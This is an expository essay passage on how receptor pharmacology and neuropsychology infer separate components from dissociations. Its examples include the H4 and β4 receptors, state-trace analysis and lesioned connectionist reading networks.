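Researchers found the gene in 1999 through a different kind of search. They collected sequences that had the general features of a GPCR but no known natural activator, which biologists call orphan receptors, and tested likely substances on each. One of the orphans bound histamine, and drugs acted on it just as they had acted on H3. Its sequence was only about 20 per cent similar to those of H1 and H2, so earlier searches for a close match to them had missed it. This is good evidence for the pharmacologists' method, because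 the successful search started from sequences rather than from their claims about H3.

| Receptor | Evidence from drugs | Gene cloned |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Antihistamines of the 1930s and 1940s; named in 1966 | early 1990s |
| H2 | Burimamide, 1972 | early 1990s |
| H3 | Histamine release in rat brain, 1983 | 1999 |
| H4 | Unexplained effects on white blood cells, from the 1970s | 2000–2001 |

### A fourth receptor in the old results

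Once biologists had the H3 gene, they searched databases for similar sequences and found one about 35 per cent identical. Six laboratories described the new receptor, H4, at almost the same time. It bound histamine tightly, but nobody knew what it did. The main clue was that it occurred mostly in bone marrow and immune cells.

Pharmacologists had come across it long before. In the 1970s, researchers studied how histamine attracts eosinophils, white blood cells involved in allergy. Concentrations of 0.1 and 1 micromolar attracted the cells, but 10 micromolar attracted them less. The H2 blocker metiamide removed this weakening, so H2 was evidently responsible for it. Neither metiamide nor the H1 blocker mepyramine prevented the attraction itself. Although no one had yet proposed H3, the researchers concluded that eosinophils carried a third histamine receptor.

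A later group found that histamine also raised calcium levels inside eosinophils and that thioperamide, an H3 blocker, prevented the rise, which suggested that the cells had H3 receptors. But the group also found that (R)-α-methylhistamine, which is more potent than histamine at H3 receptors, was less potent in eosinophils. They therefore doubted, correctly, that the receptor was H3. Thurmond writes that its identity "remained a mystery (or was perhaps ignored)" until researchers identified its gene.

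Identifying the H4 receptor was a success for genetics, as it is usually described, but the earlier drug evidence had not been misleading. Pharmacologists lacked a drug selective enough to follow it up. The first potent and selective H4 blocker, JNJ 7777120, came only after the receptor was cloned. Its binding constant was 5 and 4 nanomolar (nM) when calculated from two different eosinophil responses, and 4 nM in cells with the cloned receptor. The corresponding figures for thioperamide were 26, 26 and 27 nM.

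The discovery also showed that two older drugs act on H4. Researchers now use 4-methylhistamine, which Black used as a selective H2 agonist, as a selective H4 agonist. Burimamide activates H4 weakly. Black's case for H2 still holds because it rested on the agreement of several drugs across several tissues, but a drug is only known to be selective among the receptors on which someone has tested it.

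Drug experiments also gave too low a first count in at least two other receptor families. *Serotonin Receptors in Hippocampus* reports that John Gaddum and Zuleika Picarelli distinguished two serotonin receptors in the guinea-pig ileum in the late 1950s; the modern classification has seven classes. For somatostatin, a hormone that restrains the release of other hormones, binding experiments on rat brain revealed two kinds of site, one that bound the drug octreotide tightly and one that barely bound it. Biologists later cloned five somatostatin receptors, and *International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. CV. Somatostatin Receptors* matches the two sites to two of them. Receptors that respond alike to every available drug will look like one receptor. These cases don't give a success rate for the method, because histories rarely cover the proposals that pharmacologists dropped.

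### The β4-adrenoceptor

An error in the other direction began with the drug CGP 12177. By then pharmacologists had divided Ahlquist's beta receptors into β1, which is important in the heart; β2, which relaxes the airways; and β3, which is found in fat, the bladder and elsewhere. Chemists had developed CGP 12177 to block β1 and β2. It did so at low concentrations, but at higher concentrations it stimulated the heart. Even in amounts that block adrenaline's action, the usual beta blockers had little effect on this stimulation.

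If CGP 12177 had been acting through β1 or β2, the blockers should have stopped it. It also activates β3, but it still stimulated the heart in knockout mice that had no β3. That seemed to leave an unidentified receptor, which pharmacologists called β4.

Pharmacologists had attributed to a β4 receptor a response that came from β1. Gherbi, May and colleagues (2015), in *Negative cooperativity across β1-adrenoceptor homodimers*, cite experiments on heart tissue from mice without β2 and from mice without either β1 or β2, which showed that the response depended on β1. These experiments left open the possibility that β4 existed but needed β1 as a partner. That became much less plausible when cells that had received the β1 gene and no other beta receptor showed the same response. Baker and Hill (2007), in *Multiple GPCR conformations and signalling pathways*, credit the two results together with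 persuading pharmacologists that β1 was responsible.

Baker, Proudman and Hill (2013), in *Impact of Polymorphic Variants on the Molecular Pharmacology of the Two-Agonist Conformations*, measured how tightly three blockers bound to human β1 in hamster cells. They tested each blocker against two agonists: cimaterol, which activates β1 in the same way as adrenaline, and CGP 12177. The constants below, converted from logarithms, are equivalent to KB.

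| Blocker | Against cimaterol | Against CGP 12177 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisoprolol | 1.7 nM | 1,900 nM | about 1,100 |
| CGP 20712A | 0.14 nM | 45 nM | about 320 |
| Carvedilol | 0.05 nM | 28 nM | about 560 |

Here a single receptor produced differences of more than 300-fold, larger than the 37-fold difference between burimamide's constants in the heart and the gut, which did come from two different receptors.

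Schild's method did not reveal the problem either. When Baker and Hill plotted the results for CGP 20712A, they got straight lines with a slope of 1 against both isoprenaline and CGP 12177. By the usual standard, the blocker was competing properly with each drug. But the method can't show whether the two sites belong to different proteins.

The size of the difference also varied from drug to drug. Atenolol's constants for the two sites differed by up to a thousandfold, while those of ICI 118551, another blocker, differed by only about tenfold. The two sites thus differed in their relative affinities for the drugs, as two different receptors would. If every blocker had lost the same amount of affinity, pharmacologists might have suspected a general fault in the experiment. Proposing β4 was reasonable given the evidence available.

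Gherbi and colleagues think the second site may arise because β1 receptors form pairs, in which a drug on one receptor loosens the binding of a drug on the other. They let a fluorescent version of CGP 12177 bind to living cells, then washed the cells continuously and measured how fast it left. The rate was 0.09 per minute, so half had gone after about eight minutes. When they added ordinary CGP 12177 to the wash, the fluorescent drug left 2.2 times as fast. A drug that could bind only to vacant, independent copies of the same site would not have made bound molecules leave faster. When the researchers held receptors together in pairs, using the two halves of a fluorescent protein, adding ordinary CGP 12177 raised the rate 9.8-fold. Mutations in one membrane-crossing stretch of the receptor abolished the effect, and earlier work had shown that two amino acids in that stretch were essential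 for the second site.

So the proponents of β4 were partly right. CGP 12177 stimulated the heart through something that had its own drug selectivity and that a mutation can remove. But they were wrong to think it was another receptor with its own gene.

β4 has not quite disappeared from the literature. Pasha, Tondo and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Biology of the β3-Adrenoceptor*, describe it as a fourth, "controversial" subtype, and support it with the finding that CGP 12177 still works in mice without β3. That finding excludes β3 as the explanation, but has no bearing on β1. The β1 experiments are the relevant ones, and they explain the effect without a fourth receptor. *The Concise Guide to PHARMACOLOGY 2025/26*, the official catalogue of drug targets, lists three human beta receptors. (Turkeys do have a receptor called β4C, but this is a different matter.)

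### When a binding constant is not constant

The α1L-adrenoceptor may be a similar case. The official catalogue lists three α1 receptors: α1A, α1B and α1D. In some intact tissues, prazosin and several other α1 blockers work less well than expected from their binding to α1A, while tamsulosin and indoramin work as well as expected. Pharmacologists attributed this pattern to another receptor and named it α1L, where L stands for its low affinity for prazosin.

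Researchers then put the human α1A gene into hamster cells and tested the blockers on them. Binding measurements gave the α1A pattern, but measurements of how well the blockers opposed one of noradrenaline's effects inside the cell gave the α1L pattern. Baker and Hill therefore raise the possibility that α1L is α1A in another state.

Black's argument for H2 relied heavily on the assumption that an antagonist has the same constant wherever its receptor occurs. The assumption has held up for H2. Baker and Hill report that famotidine, a later H2 blocker, had the same constant against three different agonists in cells with the cloned receptor. They also describe experiments on the adenosine A1 receptor, which can signal through two kinds of G protein, where the constants were the same whichever route the researchers measured. But a second receptor is only one of several possible causes of a changed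 constant.

Researchers sometimes miss a second receptor that explains their results. One group found that JNJ 7777120 had a constant of 9.8 nM when histamine was attracting eosinophils but 1.6 nM when a selective H4 agonist was doing so. They took this as evidence that H4 adopts different shapes with different agonists. Thurmond pointed out that histamine also activates H2 on these cells, which opposes the attraction and distorts histamine's dose-response curve. Histamine appeared to need a concentration of 120 nM for half its maximum effect with H2 active, but only 39 nM with H2 blocked. Using the second figure lowers the constant for JNJ 7777120 from 9.8 to 3.2 nM, which removes most of the discrepancy. Thurmond works for Janssen, part of the company that developed the drug, but the correction is simple arithmetic on the other group's numbers.

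A drug's measured affinity constant may also change only because the experimenter stopped too early. Soave, Stoddart and colleagues (2016), in *Use of a new proximity assay (NanoBRET) to investigate the ligand‐binding characteristics*, measured the binding of drugs to β1 with three fluorescent probes. After an hour, the affinity of CGP 20712A appeared to vary about tenfold depending on the probe, as it might if the receptor had several states. After two hours, no significant differences remained, because the earlier measurements had been taken before binding reached equilibrium.

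### How one receptor can look like two in different tissues

Even a receptor with a single state can produce a dissociation between tissues. In 1983 Black and the pharmacologist Paul Leff published the operational model of agonism, which shows how this can happen. It separates an agonist's binding from the tissue's ability to turn that binding into a response.

As before, an agonist at concentration A occupies a fraction A / (A + KA) of the receptors. The response rises with the number of occupied receptors and then levels off. If KE is the number of occupied receptors that produces half of the tissue's greatest possible response, then in the simplest version of the model:

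response = occupied receptors / (occupied receptors + KE)

The response here is a fraction of the greatest possible one. A very high dose of agonist occupies all the receptors. If there are R of them, the agonist's maximum effect is R / (R + KE). Black and Leff wrote τ (tau) for the ratio R / KE, which gives:

maximum effect = τ / (1 + τ)

The agonist reaches 91 per cent (10/11) of the greatest possible response when τ = 10, and 9 per cent (0.1/1.1) when τ = 0.1.

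A heart and a gut could have the same receptor, but with a hundred times as many copies in the heart. An agonist with a τ of 10 in the heart would then have a τ of 0.1 in the gut. An experimenter would see a strong response in the heart and almost none in the gut, and might well conclude that the gut lacks the receptor. Testing the natural hormone might not reveal the difference in receptor number, because KE depends on the agonist as well as the tissue. A more effective agonist needs to occupy fewer receptors. If the hormone needs only a hundredth as many as the first agonist, both tissues respond to it strongly.

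| | Heart | Gut |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hormone | 99.9% (τ = 1,000) | 91% (τ = 10) |
| Weaker agonist | 91% (τ = 10) | 9% (τ = 0.1) |

Removing receptors can affect tissues just as unevenly. Suppose a drug permanently disables nine tenths of the receptors in both tissues, which divides every τ by ten. The hormone's maximum effect in the gut falls from 91 to 50 per cent. In the heart it falls only from 99.9 to 99 per cent, a drop too small to notice, because the heart had more receptors than it needed for a near-maximum response.

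This is another reason to compare tissues by KB, which doesn't depend on τ. In the model, the tissue with the higher τ gives the larger response at any given concentration, as a fraction of its greatest possible response. If the heart and gut differ only in their number of receptors, the heart gives the larger fractional response to every agonist, so that difference can't make one agonist act more strongly on the heart and another on the gut.

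The model also can't explain the effects of CGP 12177 if β1 has only one site in one state. In the model, an agonist reaches half its maximum effect at a concentration of KA / (1 + τ), which is never higher than KA. In the cells that Baker and colleagues studied, CGP 12177 blocked cimaterol with a dissociation constant of 0.13 nM. As an agonist, it needed about 14 nM to reach half its maximum effect, roughly a hundred times as much. No value of τ allows this, so pharmacologists were right that something was missing from the standard picture of β1.

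A drug can push two responses in opposite directions through the same receptor, even in the same kind of cell. Baker and Hill describe experiments on cells with the human β2 receptor in which propranolol lowered the production of cyclic AMP but partly activated a second signalling pathway, ERK.

### What counts as a receptor now

NC-IUPHAR, a committee of the International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology, decides on the names of receptors. Pharmacologists reporting to the committee classified the serotonin receptors using three kinds of evidence: operational (how selective drugs act and bind), structural (the structure of the molecule), and transductional (what the receptor does inside the cell). The case for β4 had plenty of operational evidence, but no one had identified the molecule.

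A DNA sequence alone does not establish a receptor either. Researchers once proposed a third angiotensin receptor, AT3, from DNA copied from a tumour cell line, but *The Concise Guide to PHARMACOLOGY 2025/26* notes that nobody has confirmed that a gene for it exists. Even a real gene may encode an orphan receptor, one whose natural activator is unknown. The committee's latest standards concern orphans rather than how to recognise receptors in general, but they show how much evidence the committee now wants before it links a receptor to a hormone.

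*International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. CXXII. Applying an objective evaluation* (Alexander, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) sets out the checklist and applies it to 67 orphan receptors. Reviewers asked whether a fully independent laboratory had reproduced the proposed activator's effect, whether the activator reaches an effective concentration in tissues that have the receptor, and whether it still has an effect in cells without the receptor. They also looked for antagonists that block the effect and for genetic changes to the receptor that disrupt it. No reviewer assessed a receptor on which they had published original work.

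Proof that the substance binds to the receptor is desirable but not required, because many natural activators bind too weakly for the usual methods to measure. The reviewers gave more weight to a test that few candidates pass. If an enzyme makes the activator in the body, blocking that enzyme should change the receptor's activity. This test distinguishes substances that activate the receptor in living tissue from those that do so only in a dish.

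For example, the proposed activator of the orphan receptor GPR31 is a fatty substance called 12S-HETE. In a model of liver injury, interfering with the enzyme that makes 12S-HETE gave the same protection as interfering with GPR31. The reviewers put GPR31 among the ten receptors with a strong case for a natural activator. Another 32 had a candidate that needed more work, often because no independent laboratory had confirmed it, and 25 had no candidate.

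Evidence from drugs is still important. Alexander and colleagues say that sequences are a useful first guide to naming receptors, but that "the overriding factor in determining nomenclature must be pharmacological evidence". They give the example of two receptors for the fatty substance lysophosphatidic acid, which researchers first assigned to a different family because their sequences differed so much from those of the other receptors for it.

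Black's rule of using several chemically different antagonists still applies once a receptor's gene is known, and Thurmond adds tests on knockout animals. Both kinds of evidence support the claim that histamine makes mice scratch through H4. JNJ 7777120 stops the scratching, and so do H4 blockers with different chemical structures. Mice without the H4 gene don't scratch in response to histamine or other H4 agonists. JNJ 7777120 also reduces the itch caused by substance P, but Thurmond would not attribute that to H4 without tests on knockout mice or with a chemically unrelated blocker.

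The number of receptors can still differ from the number of receptor genes. The calcitonin receptor-like receptor binds no known hormone on its own. With a small partner protein, RAMP1, it becomes the receptor for CGRP, a hormone that several migraine drugs target. With RAMP2 or RAMP3, it becomes a receptor for a different hormone, adrenomedullin. The calcitonin receptor combines with the same three partners to make three receptors for amylin. The official catalogue therefore lists six receptors made from two receptor proteins, but it lists β1 only once, although β1 has two sites. The reason seems to be that a RAMP is a separate protein with its own gene, so an experimenter can add or remove it independently. If β1's second site comes from two identical copies binding together, it involves no additional protein.

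## When does a double dissociation rule out a single mechanism?

Neuropsychologists use brain injuries the way pharmacologists use drugs, but they can't choose where an injury falls or how severe it is. One of their classic double dissociations concerns memory. A patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. He could still repeat six digits in order, a standard test of short-term memory. Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a severe head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, but he committed new material to long-term memory normally.

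The dominant theory in the 1960s was that memories reached the long-term store by passing through the short-term one. This could explain HM, who might have lost only the later stage, but it could not explain KF. Davies reports that Tim Shallice called such a case "theoretically impossible" when the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to him.

KF's case was strong evidence against that particular theory. It is harder to say whether two such patients rule out every theory with a single mechanism, because one mechanism can affect two abilities in different ways.

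### How one quantity produces both patterns

Suppose that two abilities, A and B, depend on one shared quantity p, such as the amount of healthy tissue in some part of the brain. A score of 1 is normal and 0 is a complete loss. A declines in step with p, while B needs only half of the normal amount:

A = p

B = min(1, 2p)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two values, so B never goes above 1. An injury that cuts p from 1 to 0.5 halves A but leaves B at 1, because B has spare capacity, like a heart with more receptors than it needs. This is a single dissociation, even though A and B depend on exactly the same thing.

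Shallice called results of this kind resource artefacts. He gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose a separate system for rare words, since they are just harder to read.

One quantity can also produce a double dissociation. Let the two abilities be:

A = min(1, 2p)

B = min(1, 2(1 − p))

| | p | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
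| First patient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Second patient | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

A single quantity p can produce a double dissociation if too little of it impairs A and too much impairs B. We can exclude this explanation only by assuming that neither ability falls as p rises. A double dissociation requires the first patient to be worse than the second at A but better at B. Under our assumption, if the first patient is worse at A, he must have less of p, so he can't be better at B.

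The assumption is reasonable if p is an amount of healthy tissue, but not if p is a balance between two things. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) gives an example from experiments in which people learn to sort objects that differ in two features. Let p be the share of attention a person gives the first feature. A standard model of categorisation predicts that accuracy rises with p if only the first feature matters, and is highest when p is 0.5 if both features matter equally. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 therefore improves performance on the first task and worsens it on the second.

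### Why the comparison has to be between patients

Even when both abilities rise with p, a single quantity can produce a double dissociation if the term is defined loosely. Suppose the definition requires only that one patient is better at A than at B, and another is better at B than at A. Let B equal p, and let A equal 4p − 1, kept between 0 and 1. A patient with p at 0.6 then scores 1 on A and 0.6 on B, while a patient with p at 0.25 scores 0 on A and 0.25 on B. These two patients meet the definition, but the second is worse at both tasks and differs from the first only in having more damage.

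Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. The first patient has to be significantly better than the second patient at A and significantly worse at B. HM and KF meet this standard, since each was normal where the other was badly impaired.

Comparing patients also avoids relying on the claim that ability B was completely spared, which no experiment can show. A single quantity that raises both abilities can explain the result if B fell slightly along with A, but not if B rose slightly. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, say that a single dissociation "sits on the fence" for this reason, and conclude that it has no value as evidence. When two patients have opposite impairments, both differences between them can be large, so the argument doesn't depend on a difference of zero.

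### Reversed association

Often nobody knows whether the two responses rise or fall with a shared quantity. In 1988 Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a more demanding pattern, which they called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), define it as a pattern in which both responses change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The two pairs may share a condition.

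One quantity can't produce both findings if each response is monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling as p increases. Two responses that both rise with p can't move in opposite directions, and if one rises while the other falls, they can't move in the same direction.

In the table of patients above, A drops below 1 only when p is less than 0.5, and B only when p is more than 0.5, so no value of p impairs both. A third patient with both abilities impaired would rule out this explanation. Likewise, a photograph that has lost detail in both the shadows and the bright areas needs a second quantity to explain it, such as the contrast of the film.

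We don't need to know how the injury or drug changed p. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, points out that a module may respond to an experimental manipulation in a complicated way, but its output is the same whichever measure the researcher takes. Two measures can therefore conflict in a way that no single output explains. With only one measure, Henson argues, one module could produce even an effect that reverses when another factor changes.

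Dunn and Kirsner also thought that a reversed association required two processes that vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Let A = p₁ + p₂ and B = p₁, where p₂ = −p₁², so that p₁ completely determines p₂. As p₁ increases, B keeps rising, but A = p₁ − p₁² rises only until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. This is a reversed association, even though only p₁ can vary independently.

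Eosinophils studied in the 1970s behaved much like this: high doses of histamine attracted them less than moderate doses did. The cells did have two receptors, but the dose of histamine set the activity of both, so researchers could separate them only by adding metiamide.

### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, turns this reasoning into a test on a graph. The researcher plots one response against the other, with one point for each experimental condition. If both responses depend only on p, each value of p gives one point, so the points lie on a curve. If both responses are also monotonic in p, the curve either never falls or never rises. If the responses depend on two quantities that vary, the points can spread over an area. The researcher therefore tests whether one monotonic curve fits all the points, allowing for error.

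Suppose, using invented numbers, that H units of histamine produce a fraction H / (H + 1) of the maximum response in both the gut and the heart. With mepyramine, it takes 30 times as much histamine to produce the same response in the gut, but the drug has no effect on the heart.

| Condition | Gut | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of histamine | 50% | 50% |
| 9 units of histamine | 90% | 90% |
| 9 units of histamine with mepyramine | 23% | 90% |

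The last two rows show a single dissociation, which alone could be explained by one type of receptor that mepyramine blocks equally in both tissues, if the heart has spare capacity. The first row rules this out. The gut's response is lower in the third row than in the first, so if both responses rise with a single quantity, that quantity must be lower too. But the heart's response is much higher in the third row. One selective drug, tested with two doses of histamine, therefore rules out a single mechanism of this kind, as a double dissociation would.

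The result would still not show that there are two receptors, since mepyramine might just reach the gut's cells more easily.

The same table shows why a single curve doesn't prove there is only one component. If the experimenter varies only the dose of histamine, every point falls on one rising line, even if the gut and the heart have different receptors. Dunn and colleagues recommend trying other interventions when a single curve might have arisen this way.

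Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used the method to re-examine well-known evidence for two kinds of thinking. In one experiment from 2005, people judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically, when some conclusions were believable and others were not. Under time pressure, people paid less attention to logic and more to believability. Psychologists had taken this as evidence for a fast, intuitive process and a slower, deliberate one.

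Stephens and colleagues plotted how often people accepted each kind of argument under time pressure against how often they accepted it without time pressure. The points lay very close to a single rising curve. One quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, could explain the results if time pressure changed how this quantity translated into answers. The usual statistical tests had not shown this because they assume that equal changes in the underlying quantity produce equal changes in the acceptance rate, which can't be true near 0 or 100 per cent.

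Their full analysis covered nine papers on reasoning and 28 on how people learn categories. Much of the evidence for two reasoning processes disappeared, as did most of the evidence for two systems of category learning.

### What state-trace analysis counts

Bamber later co-wrote one of the main criticisms of how psychologists use his method. He and Ashby argue that the method counts the quantities that vary in an experiment, which need not correspond to systems or components.

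They imagine firing a cannon across a flat plain while varying the angle of the barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball. An observer records how high the ball goes, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. Without air resistance, height and time depend only on the ball's initial upward speed, so plotting one against the other gives a single curve. Distance also depends on the ball's horizontal speed, so plotting height against distance fills an area, which shows that at least two quantities are varying.

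But the plot can't determine what those quantities are, because several descriptions fit the data. The quantities could be the ball's initial speed and its direction. They could also be its upward and horizontal motion, since gravity affects only the upward motion. The flight could also be described as a single process, because Newton's laws explain all of it.

A second quantity may lie outside the mechanism under study. Dunn and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a memory task disrupted learning of rule-based categories but had little effect on learning of other categories. In a later study, the results fitted one curve when the researchers excluded participants who had learned nothing. Including these non-learners moved the points further from the curve, because their proportion differed between the two kinds of category.

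Ashby and Bamber also prove a more general result. They define a single-system model as one where changing any parameter changes both responses or neither. In a model with several systems, some parameters can affect one system without affecting another. Either kind of model can reproduce any plot that the other produces, unless the plot contains a perfectly horizontal or vertical stretch. This exception helps little in practice, because researchers would struggle to distinguish a horizontal stretch from a slight slope, and a response that has reached its ceiling also produces a horizontal stretch.

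Dunn and colleagues had already agreed that the method can't distinguish several parameters of one system from parameters of several systems. They add that no statistical procedure could, since psychologists have no agreed definition of a system. They disagree with Ashby mainly about single dissociations. Ashby had argued that ten single dissociations are together strong evidence for a theory with several systems if it correctly predicts them and no single-system theory can explain them all. Dunn and colleagues reply that even a hundred would provide no support if each fitted a single curve.

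Ten dissociations might each fit a different curve, but a theory that explains the same two responses by one quantity, with a fixed relationship to each, must fit all ten with the same curve. Researchers should therefore plot comparable results together.

### Two tasks that differ in one small step

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), raises a different problem. Suppose two tasks use the same machinery except for one tiny step in each. Damage to the first task's unique step can abolish that task and leave the other intact, and damage to the second task's unique step can do the reverse. Even a complete double dissociation therefore would not show that separate systems perform the two tasks.

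Food allergies are a real example of a double dissociation. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

This is a good argument against inferring two large systems, but the two small steps are still real. They can fail separately, and each would count as a component if it did a specifiable job. The mistake is to conclude that each component performs a whole task when it performs only a small part of one.

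In other cases, neither task has a part of its own. Chater imagines one athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin and another with blisters from putting the shot. Each is bad at the event that caused the blisters and fairly good at the other, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. But both events use the whole hand.

Compensation can produce the same pattern. People normally use their right hand and their legs for both writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can't write properly but can pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The injuries only show which losses people can work around in each task, not that the right hand is the writing component and the legs are the fruit-picking component. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) also treats compensation as a possible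 cause of double dissociations, along with changes in how the brain controls and recruits its networks.

Parts that can be damaged separately may also have no natural boundary between them. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots, one who sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another with the reverse pattern. The cells that respond to these two places can fail separately, but they belong to one continuous map of the visual field.

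### Proof or evidence

Davies treats a double dissociation as evidence rather than proof, but he doesn't think it is unusual in this respect. He notes that psychologists have published a paper called "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but none called "Reaction times don't mean much".

On his view, the useful question is how far a double dissociation should change the balance between particular theories. He uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. For a theory with two separate routes and a theory with one:

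new odds = old odds × (probability of the result with two routes / probability of the result with one route)

Davies points out that a double dissociation can raise the odds of a two-route theory without making it more likely than a single-route theory. Davies cites simulated damage to a single-route network, which gives a probability of about 1.3 in a million for a double dissociation. Suppose the probability were 100 in a million under a two-route theory. A double dissociation would then multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 77. If other evidence had already made the single-route theory 100 times as likely as the two-route theory, the single-route theory would still be slightly more likely.

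A double dissociation is weaker evidence against a single mechanism when researchers search for unusual patients. Even if any two random injuries are very unlikely to produce one, there can be a good chance of finding such a pair among thousands of injuries. If both theories make it likely that a pair will turn up eventually, finding one does little to distinguish them. Researchers therefore need to know how many cases they searched, as well as how striking the best two were.

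A single dissociation can also be strong evidence against a theory that rules it out. KF's normal long-term memory was strong evidence against the idea that all memories pass through the short-term store, even without the case of HM. Chater, despite his doubts about double dissociations, agrees that a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. Dunn and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a dissociation has no evidential value. Their conclusion is more convincing if it is limited to whether one unspecified quantity could explain the result.

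Failing to find a dissociation is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because two components might lie so close together in the brain that almost any injury damages both.

### Which conclusion each pattern supports

The patterns differ in how much they establish and in what a researcher has to assume first.

| Pattern | Assumption about any shared quantity | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
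| Single dissociation | none | the responses do not depend on it in the same way |
| Double dissociation | none | the responses do not depend on it in the same way |
| Double dissociation, with each patient better than the other at one task | both responses rise with it | at least two quantities are involved |
| Reversed association | each response is monotonic | at least two quantities are involved |

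To infer two separable causal factors from two quantities, researchers also have to show that one can change while the other stays fixed. They could show this for the receptors on eosinophils by using metiamide, but not by varying the dose of histamine.

None of these patterns establishes a distinct component that researchers can recognise in other settings. The proposed β4 receptor, for example, turned out to be a second site on the β1 receptor, not a separate receptor. To establish a distinct component, researchers need a prediction about a new setting, such as that burimamide would bind about as tightly in the rat uterus as in the guinea-pig heart.

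## What do lesions reveal in systems whose design is known?

Pharmacologists could eventually check the receptors they had inferred against cloned genes. Neuropsychologists have no comparable way to check the parts of the mind they infer. Some researchers have instead tested the reasoning on artificial systems whose design they know. They damage the system, infer its parts from the effects, and compare their answer with the design.

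Most of these experiments used connectionist networks, small neural networks that psychologists built as models of abilities such as reading. Each network passes a pattern from a layer of input units to a layer of output units, usually through one or more layers of hidden units. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs are right. The researcher then removes some of the units or connections to imitate a brain injury.

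*Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* (Ganis and Chater, 1991) describes an early example that C. C. Wood published in 1978. Wood's network learned two patterns that differed at only two units. Removing one of those units damaged the network's memory for one pattern, and removing the second damaged its memory for the other pattern, even though both memories were spread across all the connections. Shallice objected that no single neuron is likely to matter that much in a brain with millions of neurons, so a properly distributed memory would probably not show a double dissociation.

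### Two places to damage a reading network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reported a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "log", and abstract words, such as "loss". It did not depend on removing particular units. Two real patients had shown the same pattern. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones.

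The network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), an earlier study of a reading disorder. Bullinaria describes its layout in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of a word's meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Signals passed from letters to meaning through ten hidden units, and from meaning to sound through another ten. The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one over several cycles. Another ten did the same for speech sounds. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words and gave the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

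Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan explain that concrete words had more features, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on the path from the letters. Abstract words had fewer features for the clean-up units to work with, so they needed a more accurate signal from the letters.

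In Plaut's network, both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so neither kind had its own module. Someone who knew only the pattern of errors might well have proposed a separate module for each.

The results also varied a lot between individual lesions. Plaut compared lesions of the same size and concluded that the spread of outcomes made it risky to rely on single patients. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) reported in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage at either place could produce either deficit, although each place had its typical one. A researcher who examined only one damaged copy of the network could therefore have attributed its errors to the wrong set of connections.

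### A thousand lesions of the same size

Juola and Plunkett (1998) focused on this variation in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. Only 26 of the nouns (such as "mouse", plural "mice") and 122 of the verbs were irregular. They then damaged one trained network in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3 per cent of its connections.

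The undamaged network was right on 99 per cent of regular nouns but 77 per cent of irregular ones, so Juola and Plunkett expressed each score after damage as a percentage of the undamaged score. Most lesions caused moderate impairment, a few caused very little or a great deal, and the scores formed a skewed bell curve. Some lesions improved performance on one kind of word, apparently by removing connections that had been causing errors.

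Juola and Plunkett found that a lesion that was unusually bad for irregular nouns was not always unusually bad for regular verbs. One lesion spared irregular nouns and impaired regular verbs, and another did the reverse. They argued that such pairs are just the extremes of ordinary variation. Hospitals see many people with head injuries, but neuropsychologists mostly publish the few with striking symptoms.

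With 1,065 lesions there are 566,580 possible pairs, so this is an extreme case of searching for unusual patients. The small number of irregular nouns probably exaggerated the effect, because the undamaged network got only 20 of them right and each one counted for five percentage points. Juola and Plunkett found fewer extreme cases when they compared irregular with regular verbs. Very few lesions left the network performing much better on irregular verbs than on regular ones.

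Variation of this kind is less of a problem for someone who repeatedly damages the same place and gets the same deficit on average.

### Why the effect shrinks in larger networks

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater found that double dissociations tended to disappear in larger distributed networks. They trained networks on regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular items, which did not. In small networks, random damage sometimes impaired the regular items more and sometimes the irregular ones. In larger networks, damage consistently impaired the irregular items first, which left only a single dissociation.

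Bullinaria explains this by looking at what a single output unit receives. Each hidden unit contributes its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection, and the output depends on the sum of these contributions. If C is one contribution divided by the sum, then removing it has this effect:

new sum = (1 − C) × old sum

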